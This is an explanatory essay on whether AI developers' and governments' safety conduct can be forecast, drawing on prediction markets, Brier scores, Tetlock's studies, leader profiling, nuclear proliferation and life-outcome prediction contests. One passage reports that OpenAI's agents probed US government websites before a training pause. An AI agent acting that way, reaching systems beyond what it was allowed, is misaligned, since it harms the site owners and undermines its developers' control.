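Kalshi is an American exchange where people bet real money on events. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of about 10 per cent. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. It opened in December 2024 and runs until 1 January 2027, unless a pause ends it sooner. On 3 June 2026 the price was 10 cents, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Five days later it was 13 cents, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

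On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, tests and product work continued. OpenAI says it restarted its largest run on 28 August.

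The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the attack. OpenAI had also found that its unreleased Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further protections. This written commitment may have contributed to the pause, although OpenAI's safety culture had drawn the most criticism from former staff of any company's. Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment six months before the pause.

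In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Either pause seems to meet Kalshi's terms, which set no minimum length and cover "any model". But the rules summary shown to traders names only The New York Times as the source for the outcome, while the full terms also accept announcements by the companies. The terms let Kalshi review a disputed outcome, and decide the payouts itself if it can't determine the outcome when the contract expires. It is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out.

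If the answer is Yes, a 10 per cent forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, which is very bad. If the answer is No, the score is 0.01. For a 13 per cent forecast, the scores are 0.76 and 0.02.

The contract's wording may have mattered more than anyone's view of the companies. In January 2026 a Kalshi user called quinz complained that companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns", according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. If quinz was right, the contract should have paid out long before August. Longterm Wiki suggests traders were betting on whether The New York Times would publish a certain kind of article.

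The August pause might not count under the rules of other forecasting questions. The Metaculus question required a pause in all training runs above a certain size, but OpenAI chose which runs to pause partly by their purpose and the kind of training. Habryka's market required a pause of at least a month. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25 per cent in May 2026 and covered only companies with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was not publicly traded in August, so whoever resolved the market would have to decide whether its private valuation counted.

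A Yes would not prove that 10 per cent was a poor forecast, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. The June prices also came before the Hugging Face attack. Suppose traders saw a 15 per cent chance of a major incident by the end of the year, a 50 per cent chance of a pause after one, and a 3 per cent chance of a pause without one. The overall chance of a pause would be 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 10 per cent. These traders could have judged OpenAI's response well and still been surprised by the attack. Testing their judgement of the company would require asking them how likely a pause was if a major incident happened.

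### How much the scores can show

The closed and disputed questions with a known probability give the following scores.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: pause in large training runs before 2026 | 4% (December 2024) | No | 0.002 |
| Manifold: Anthropic announces an ASL-4 model by the end of 2025 | 6% (January 2025) | No | 0.004 |
| Manifold: Anthropic's commitments force a one-month pause | 21% (February 2025) | In effect No | 0.044 |
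| Manifold: Anthropic announces an ASL-3 model by the end of 2025 | 72% (April 2025) | Disputable | 0.078 if Yes, 0.518 if No |
| Kalshi: any pause for safety reasons before 2027 | 10% (June 2026) | Apparently Yes | 0.81 if Yes, 0.01 if No |

The average score is 0.19 if both disputed answers are Yes, but it could be as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.28 depending on how a judge reads the two rules. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. With so few questions, the choice of judge can determine whether the same forecasts score much better than that or worse.

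Forecasters also erred in both directions. Traders who gave Anthropic's commitments a 21 per cent chance of forcing a pause trusted a written policy too much, while those who put the chance of any pause at 10 per cent seem to have expected too little caution. More cynicism wouldn't have corrected both errors, because it would have improved forecasts about Anthropic's pledge in February but worsened those about OpenAI's training in August.

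These questions help even less in deciding which company to worry about. Most are about whether at least one of several companies will do something. One of the few about executives, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, has the same form and stood at 10 per cent in July 2026. A forecast for a whole group has no AUC, because it doesn't rank the members. The 2023 Metaculus question listed three companies separately, but all three answers were No, so there was no offender to rank above the others.

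The prices themselves may not mean much, because a wrong price can last in a market this small. On the day ClearMarket recorded a price of 10 cents, traders had exchanged $4 in the previous 24 hours. A trader who thought the true chance of a pause was 5 per cent could pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if nobody pauses, and expect a profit of 5 cents after seven months, before fees. She could hardly buy enough contracts to make this worth the trouble.

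People seem more willing to bet on products than on safety conduct. By mid-August 2026, traders had put $161,418 into Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026). They gave Astra a 13 per cent chance of coming out by the end of August and a 78 per cent chance by the end of September. OpenAI released it in September, so those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.05. This is only one release, but it suggests forecasters can predict a company's behaviour fairly well when the event is clear and they can make money.

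Kalshi also bars the people who know most, including employees of the four companies and anyone else with important non-public information, from trading the pause contract. The ban is reasonable because insiders can abuse these markets. In July 2026 a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 by betting on Trump's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has warned that such contracts are easier to manipulate because they depend on "the discrete conduct of a person". A pause contract has a similar weakness, since a few executives decide whether to pause and what to call it. But without insiders, the price can't reflect warnings like those the two OpenAI employees sent to their managers.

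### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could answer many more of these questions than volunteers do, but nobody seems to have published a scored record of how well they predict developers' safety conduct. FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, has made a related forecast. It gives OpenAI a 17 per cent chance of releasing a "step change" model that meets its criteria by the end of March 2027, and a 46 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Its reasons include OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's statement that it is holding back stronger capabilities. FutureSearch therefore treats caution as a cause of delay, but the forecast will be scored on what OpenAI releases, and neither deadline has passed.

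Questions about past events are a poor test of a new model's forecasting, because its training data may include the answers. A model asked in 2027 whether Anthropic would drop its pledge might answer correctly only because its training data included the news that it did. Researchers would have to collect the model's forecasts before the events and wait for the outcomes, as they do with human forecasters. They should also compare models from different developers, in case a model trained by OpenAI is biased in OpenAI's favor.

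AI systems might be more useful for finding out what has already happened. A model could compare each new safety framework with the previous version and list every weakened sentence for a person to check. That would give forecasters a record of outcomes for a dozen companies, including changes nobody had thought to bet on.

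## Can the conduct of governments and their leaders be forecast?

Researchers have scored tens of thousands of forecasts about political events, but only a handful about AI companies' safety conduct. People can predict political events better than chance, especially when they are only weeks away. Knowing a leader's background helps a little, though most leaders with a worrying background never do what forecasters feared. Decisions that one leader can make in secret are the hardest to forecast, and a decision to rush a dangerous technology could easily be one of them.

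### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists to forecast political and economic events, then compared their forecasts with what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). He needed so many because a single forecast can fail through bad luck as well as bad judgement, as Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

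Each expert rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the ratings had to add up to ten. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't.

The specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, or to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. Journalists often summarised this as experts doing no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study did not show this. Accuracy fell as events got further in the future, at a rate that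 depended on the region and the subject.

Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) objects that Tetlock asked about controversial matters, so his results don't show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. The objection is fair, but it hardly applies to forecasts of AI policy, where nearly every important question is controversial.

Tetlock also asked forecasters a few much longer-range questions. In 1988 and 1997, they estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and some also estimated the chance of border changes. The results, complete by 2022, showed that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer horizons on subjects where specialists had no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and that the forecasters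 had little time to think.

A longer horizon makes it harder to say when something will happen, but makes a rare event more likely to happen at least once. If a government has a 4 per cent chance of taking some step each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is 18 per cent over five years and 64 per cent over 25. A forecaster who has labelled a regime "aggressive" may give almost the same figure for both periods, because the label doesn't change with time. Similarly, a shortcut by at least one AI developer becomes more likely when there are more developers.

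### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five university teams competed to make the best forecasts of world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning team's methods. Over two years, the team's volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

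Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned most volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. They taught these volunteers to start from the base rate of similar events and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

The researchers' Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because they add up the errors for every possible answer. The table halves the scores, which puts yes-or-no questions on the same scale as the earlier scores for AI companies, where saying 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. These are the second year's results for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

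| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone did little better in the first week than someone who always said 50 per cent. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had reached the top by luck. But the elite teams combined talented people with talented colleagues, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of their accuracy came from their own talent and how much from their colleagues.

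The low scores for the last week partly reflect how easy some questions had become. If Berlusconi is still in office three days before the deadline, a forecaster needs little insight to expect him to stay. The organisers also had to be able to verify the answer to every question later, so a tournament can't measure how well people forecast decisions that a government keeps secret.

### Profiling leaders from a distance

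Intelligence agencies can't ask a foreign leader to take a personality test, so political psychologists have developed ways to assess leaders' personalities from what they say and how they have lived.

Margaret Hermann's method, leadership trait analysis, counts words in a leader's interview answers, because speeches are more likely to have been written by someone else. She measures seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and belief in one's ability to control events. For "conceptual complexity", a coder counts words that allow for nuance, such as "possibly", and words that don't, such as "certainly". A leader who uses 30 of the first and 70 of the second scores 0.30.

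Hermann reported that her profiles agreed well with the ratings of people who had dealt with the leaders in person. That suggests the method measures something real about leaders, but not that it can predict their decisions. Stephen Dyson used the method in 2006 to study Tony Blair's answers in Parliament, and found that Blair believed unusually strongly in his control over events and saw the world in unusually simple terms. This fits Blair's decision to invade Iraq, but Dyson published the profile three years after the invasion.

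Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about politics instead of his personality. Nathan Leites began this work around 1950 with a study of the Soviet leadership, and Alexander George later turned it into ten questions, such as whether the leader sees the political world as friendly or hostile. Stephen Walker and colleagues made the answers countable by classifying verbs. If a leader describes other countries as doing *c* cooperative things and *h* hostile ones, his view of the world scores

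(*c* − *h*) / (*c* + *h*),

which runs from −1 to 1. Seventy cooperative acts and thirty hostile ones give 0.40. Walker and colleagues found that Jimmy Carter's scores became more hostile after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The measure therefore responds to events, which supports its validity but limits its use for forecasting, because a shock can change the score as well as the policy. Most tests of the method compare a leader's words with his conduct in the same period.

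Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded the CIA's unit for profiling leaders, studied a leader's childhood, career and behaviour in earlier crises, then described how the leader would probably behave under pressure. President Carter read the unit's profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat before the Camp David peace talks in 1978, and praised them.

In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Post told Congress that Saddam Hussein was a dangerous but rational man who often miscalculated. He thought Saddam could reverse course if he believed it would save his power and reputation. Saddam did not withdraw before the war, but the profile was compatible with either outcome. The profile may well have helped negotiators, but Post gave no probability that anyone could score, and his method is the least validated of the three.

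### Soldiers, rebels and the bomb

*Why Leaders Fight*, by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, compares the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders over more than a century. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely to start armed disputes than those who had fought, and former rebels were more likely still. According to a Cambridge Blog post about the book, such experiences are "not perfect predictors", and Jimmy Carter is an exception because he served on submarines without seeing combat but was hardly an aggressive president.

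Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons, the closest parallel to predicting who will pursue a dangerous technology. They examined 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, and defined a rebel as anyone who had previously taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government. They argue that former rebels prize national independence, distrust allies' promises and tolerate more risk. Mao Zedong, for example, thought other countries would not take China seriously without the bomb.

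They count 41 leaders in 16 countries who pursued nuclear weapons, 29 of them former rebels. Their main model controls for alliances, wealth and other differences between countries. In that model, a former rebel had a nearly 25 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 per cent for a similar leader who had never been a rebel. This roughly sixfold difference is comparable to those for police officers with high risk scores and financial advisers with a record.

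However, a rebel past was too common to identify the dangerous leaders. Former rebels accounted for about 36 per cent of the yearly observations. In the 1980s, they were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.4 per cent of their observations, compared with 2.2 per cent for other leaders, so an analyst who flagged every former rebel would have been wrong more than nine times in ten.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz also report an AUC of 0.97, far higher than any method for predicting individual misconduct. But they tested the model on the same data they had used to build it. The model also includes the number of years a leader has been in office without pursuing the bomb, and most of the cases it has to identify are easy ones, in which a leader is continuing a programme from the year before. Having been a rebel still mattered when the researchers looked only at new programmes, but the 0.97 does not measure how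 well the model would identify the next one.

Half of the 29 former rebels led two countries, France and Yugoslavia, where many politicians of that generation had fought in the wartime resistance. Several of them inherited a programme, so their decisions were not independent. Fuhrmann and Horowitz reply that the result holds when they exclude the French leaders and when they compare leaders of the same country. The result is therefore probably not peculiar to France, but it is based on few cases.

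The political scientist Mark Bell ran a tougher test of the factors that earlier researchers had used to explain nuclear proliferation, checking whether models built on some cases could predict others. The models generally predicted poorly, and no factor was a consistently good predictor. One possible reason is that the causes of proliferation have changed. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that most researchers treat the causes as the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get and there is now a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

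Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, had already warned against rushing statistical results of this kind into policy. They argue that the start and end dates of many nuclear programmes are uncertain, and that researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change the findings. They also say that researchers choose data sets for convenience and overlook prestige and the power of bureaucracies.

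### The bombs that were never built

Public forecasts of nuclear proliferation have usually been too high. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be "fifteen or twenty" nuclear powers by 1975 (quoted by Logan, a critic of such warnings). Only about half a dozen countries had tested or built a bomb by then. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic. Independent experts' forecasts were more so than those of intelligence agencies.

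These forecasters often seem to have confused the ability to build a bomb with the decision to build one. Montgomery adds in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that even a government that wants the bomb may gain little by buying the technology. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole plans for a uranium centrifuge from a European company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the company had abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete. By one estimate, Pakistan took six years to make it work, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two on average. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies also learned what to look for.

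Some of the warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. Yusuf finds that intelligence estimates influenced American policy in some periods, and that outside powers often held programmes back, for instance by promising to defend countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. A forecast of what a country will do if nobody intervenes is hard to score once somebody has intervened, though forecasters can't claim credit for every disaster that didn't happen.

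Intelligence analysts have a better record, although researchers disagree about how good it is. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and found that close to 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, an improvement he attributes to learning from the early failures. However, many countries never tried to build a bomb, so an analyst who always predicted restraint might also have scored well.

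Estimates of capabilities are more disputed. *Weapons grade*, by Koch, reports that Montgomery looked at 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons and concluded that the United States had overestimated nine of them. An article on Good Authority, a political science website, argues that American agencies have more often underestimated nuclear programmes, and that Iraq in 2003 was a major exception. The answer may depend on which countries a researcher includes, because false alarms are easier to find in a study that starts with suspected countries.

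### Trump, guardrails and the accord

In mid-September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

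The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is less of a reversal than it appears, even though it came within about two weeks of Trump's statement. A forecaster who relied on that statement would have been right to predict that he would impose no binding rules that month, but wrong to predict that the White House would do nothing about AI safety. A vague question such as "Will Trump support AI safety measures?" would have hidden this difference.

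The government's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year was harder to foresee. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American firm, so a forecaster relying on base rates would have put the chance close to zero. Many people saw the label as punishment for Anthropic's stance in a disagreement over its military contract, while Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, presented it as a matter of national security.

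Traders were more confident about what would happen next, according to Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90 to 76 per cent, then rose back to 83. Traders in another market put the label's chance of surviving at only 28 per cent. Alexander thinks traders expected the courts to side with Anthropic, partly because the Pentagon planned to keep using Anthropic's models for six months and had signed a similar contract with OpenAI.

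Hegseth had written that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which might have left the company without data centres. Anthropic replied that the label covered only work on Pentagon contracts, and the lawyers Alexander had read mostly agreed. The traders were therefore forecasting what judges and lobbyists would do as much as what Hegseth would do. The valuation price fell, which also suggests that they had not fully expected his decision. The later recovery in prices is not evidence that they could have predicted it.

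### War games

Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented move until someone has thought of it, and war games help with this. The organisers describe a crisis and assign people to play the governments involved. Each team chooses a move, an umpire or a set of rules determines what follows, and the teams move again. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, the players represent companies as well as governments.

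A good player can expose a danger the planners overlooked. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He used motorcycle messengers so the Americans couldn't intercept his orders, then sank much of their simulated fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and continued under tighter rules.

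Van Riper showed that such an attack was possible, but not how likely a real commander was to try it. Suppose that organisers run an AI game ten times, and the team playing a government orders the release of an untested model in six of them. That does not mean the real government has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, because the organisers chose a crisis tense enough to be interesting, the players risked nothing by being reckless, and the umpire decided the consequences. Forecasters would still need to estimate how likely the crisis is, and how closely the players resemble the people who would be in charge.

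### Published laws and secret decisions

Governments are easier to forecast than companies when they have to act through a public procedure. A developer can rewrite its safety framework in private and publish the result, but a legislature has to debate a bill and vote on it. In the spring of 2026, for example, forecasters could judge the chances of a bill requiring proof of citizenship from new American voters by counting votes, without having to understand anyone's character. The bill had passed the House, but it was publicly known to lack the votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

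An executive order can bypass much of this. There were rumours that Trump would declare an emergency and take control of elections, which he denied. Forecasters had to guess what one man would do, and knowing the law helped them mainly to predict whether the courts would stop him.

Decisions about dangerous technology are often of this second sort. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that launched a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's backing, and they point out that even democracies run these programmes with unusual secrecy and discretion. Dictators face even fewer obstacles. Way and Weeks (2012) argue that rulers who concentrate power in their own hands have more to gain from the bomb and less to lose by pursuing it. Montgomery notes that most such regimes pursue it more often but succeed less often, because they govern badly. A forecaster who correctly predicts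 that such a regime will try to build the bomb could therefore still be wrong to expect it to succeed.

Secrecy also protects governments better than companies. An AI company's staff can talk to reporters, and its investors and customers may demand information, whereas a government can classify a project and prosecute those who reveal it. Even within a government, officials may not know about a decision their leader has made, or the leader may learn late of one that officials made. In 1969, for example, India's atomic energy commission decided to build a small reactor without asking the prime minister, Indira Gandhi.

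The Good Authority article reports that American intelligence about nuclear programmes was better where international inspectors monitored civilian technology. It was worse for large and complex programmes, and collecting more information about them did not seem to help.

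## Are individual decisions unpredictable in principle?

Some individual decisions are unpredictable in principle, but only in special cases, such as when an executive reads a forecast about himself and does the opposite. When a forecast is wrong, it is usually because the forecaster lacked an important fact, had too few similar cases to learn from, or could not have known about a later event that changed the outcome. More data or better inspection can fix only some of these problems.

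### Four reasons a forecast can fail

People who call human behaviour unpredictable may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing | An executive has already told his deputy to skip a test, and the forecaster doesn't know | Finding out |
| The sample is too small | The forecaster knows a great deal about 40 AI leaders but can't tell which facts matter | More cases |
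| Chance events decide the outcome | The head of testing falls ill in the week before a release | Forecasting later, when less can still happen |
| Nobody could predict the act even with full data | The executive will read any forecast and do the opposite | Sometimes, keeping the forecast secret |

Only the last claim implies that a decision is unpredictable in principle. But a single failed forecast looks the same whichever claim is true, so researchers have to compare many forecasts to tell the claims apart.

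### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 contest in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how the lives of American children would turn out. The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large US city around the year 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. They also saw how half the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict six outcomes at that age for the rest, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

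The organisers scored the predictions with

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

An *R*² of 0 is no better than predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no outcome, *R*² is the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than the score from always predicting the base rate. If the forecaster scores 0.176 and the base rate prediction scores 0.24, *R*² is 0.27.

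The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used only the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they made their worst errors on the same families. For evictions and layoffs, these were mostly the families that experienced the event. This suggests that other rare events, such as an executive taking a dangerous shortcut, will also be hard to forecast.

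The contest's poor results are hard to blame on one team's method, but they don't show why every team failed. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

The six outcomes were not unusually difficult. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri et al., 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes and got a median *R*² of 0.03. For the typical outcome, thousands of models improved on the *R*² of a one-variable model by only 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53), which usually change slowly or follow a steady path.

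Measures that combined several questions were also somewhat more predictable than single answers, which is consistent with Epstein's argument about averaging. A decision to skip a test resembles a single answer more than it resembles someone's height.

### Where the errors came from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction.

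Some had experienced events that happened too late to appear in the data. Bella's father died after the last survey the teams could use, her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. During the one term that counted, Charles was taking online classes in his basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale, but his was 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

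Other causes existed earlier, but the surveys missed them or recorded them too crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police. The interviewers found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the overall predictions.

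Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = (variation among people who look identical in the data) + (error in estimating their average)².

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of irreducible error and learning error. Suppose that 30 per cent of the executives who look identical in her data will take a shortcut, but she gives each a 50 per cent chance. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the learning error is (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04, so her expected Brier score is 0.25.

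With more cases she could learn that the true figure is 30 per cent, which would remove the 0.04. To reduce the 0.21, she needs a new fact about the executives. If their internal emails let her divide them into two equal groups, one with a 10 per cent risk and the other with a 50 per cent risk, the irreducible error falls to 0.17. But each group has only half the cases, so her estimates may get worse. Even if all 12,942 variables in the Challenge had been yes-or-no questions, they would have allowed more combinations of answers than the number of people who have ever lived.

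AI leaders are so few that each new fact soon leaves the forecaster with a group of one.

The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because new information can reduce this error. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that any claim about unpredictability depends on the information available, and that nobody can know whether they have reached the limit. So although the Challenge shows that a great deal of ordinary survey data wasn't enough to predict children's lives, it can't show that those lives are unpredictable in principle.

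### Births and deaths

A contest in the Netherlands came closer to separating the effects of missing data, small samples and chance. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some learned from a survey with outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people, while others used official records for about four million.

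The survey data set was smaller than the official records but produced better predictions. The best survey model identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of its positive predictions were right. The best model using official records identified 64 per cent, but only 55 per cent of its positive predictions were right. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the difference, but the survey model also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

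The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child. Four million records of jobs, incomes and families lacked that answer and could not make up for it. Adding more records beyond about 100,000 cases hardly helped.

Sivak and colleagues estimated how much chance limits predictions of births by simulating conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of births that were predicted with the share of predicted births that happened. A perfect score is 1. Someone who knew everybody's age, partnership status and intentions would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey sample, while the best model scored 0.76. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only some of the error, though the simulation left out other kinds of chance, such as losing a job.

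Rich data have worked better for predicting deaths. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on the records of Denmark's six million residents. They turned each person's diagnoses, jobs, income and moves into something like a text, then predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. The model scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 11 per cent better than the older methods they tried.

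Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reports that the model was more than 78 per cent accurate. That number means little unless we know what share of the people in the test died, because predicting that everybody would live might have been more accurate.

The Danish model had health records, and illness often leads directly to death. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an *R*² of just 0.013 for predictions of lifespan based only on social and demographic facts. In the Dutch contest, a version of life2vec did slightly worse than ordinary decision trees. Knowing about the process that leads to an outcome seems to matter more than knowing a lot about the person's life. For a dangerous shortcut, the useful evidence would be test schedules and internal messages rather than the executive's biography.

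An executive's intentions would be useful too, but he has more reason to hide them than a Dutch couple planning a baby.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow.

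This argument is convincing when a forecast depends on the content of a discovery. In 2010 nobody could have asked whether OpenAI would properly isolate its hacking agents, because neither the company nor the agents existed. But a forecaster can often predict that a discovery will happen without being able to make it. Manifold's traders thought it likely that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 model in 2025, though presumably few of them could have built one.

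Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. His argument rules out a detailed forecast of AI companies' conduct in 2050, when they may be using models and safeguards that nobody has yet imagined, but it doesn't rule out predicting whether a company will run an existing test on its next model.

### MacIntyre's four sources

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a broader argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He listed four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, the first a version of the one Popper identified.

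| Source | MacIntyre's reason | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radically new ideas | To predict the invention of the wheel, someone would have to describe a wheel, and so invent it | Forecasts that depend on the details of a future invention | Forecasts about existing models and safeguards |
| Decisions not yet made | People can't predict what they will choose while they are still making up their minds | Relying on an undecided executive's forecast of his own conduct | Forecasts by other people |
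| Strategy | People try to guess one another's plans and hide their own | Reliably predicting each move of a skilled opponent | Sometimes, predicting how often he will make a certain move |
| Pure chance | Trivial accidents can have enormous effects | Certainty about a single decision | Probabilities |

MacIntyre's argument about undecided people applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In the Dutch contest, a model that used only people's stated intentions had an F1 score of 0.64, so many people could predict their own conduct quite well three years ahead. If MacIntyre replied that these people had already decided, his argument would cover only executives who are still undecided. Even then, a colleague who has watched an executive make similar choices may know what he will do before he knows it himself.

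The strategic argument is stronger. Suppose a regulator can inspect one of a company's two laboratories each month, and the company wants to skip safety checks at the other. If the company could predict the visits, it would never get caught, so the regulator should choose by tossing a coin. For the same reason, the company should choose at random where to skip the checks. Neither can predict the other's next move, but over many months each laboratory will get about half the visits.

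Even that kind of regularity may be hard to learn if the players don't know what their opponents want. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* finds an inherent tension between rationality and prediction in such games.

Most dangerous shortcuts don't resemble this game, though. An executive who skips a test to meet a release date gains nothing by surprising a forecaster. He may hide the decision, which gives the forecaster worse data but doesn't make the decision random.

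### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the conduct it describes, which makes it a reflexive prediction. If a newspaper reports that a company will probably skip a test, the company may run the test to avoid embarrassment, or its rivals may skip theirs to keep up.

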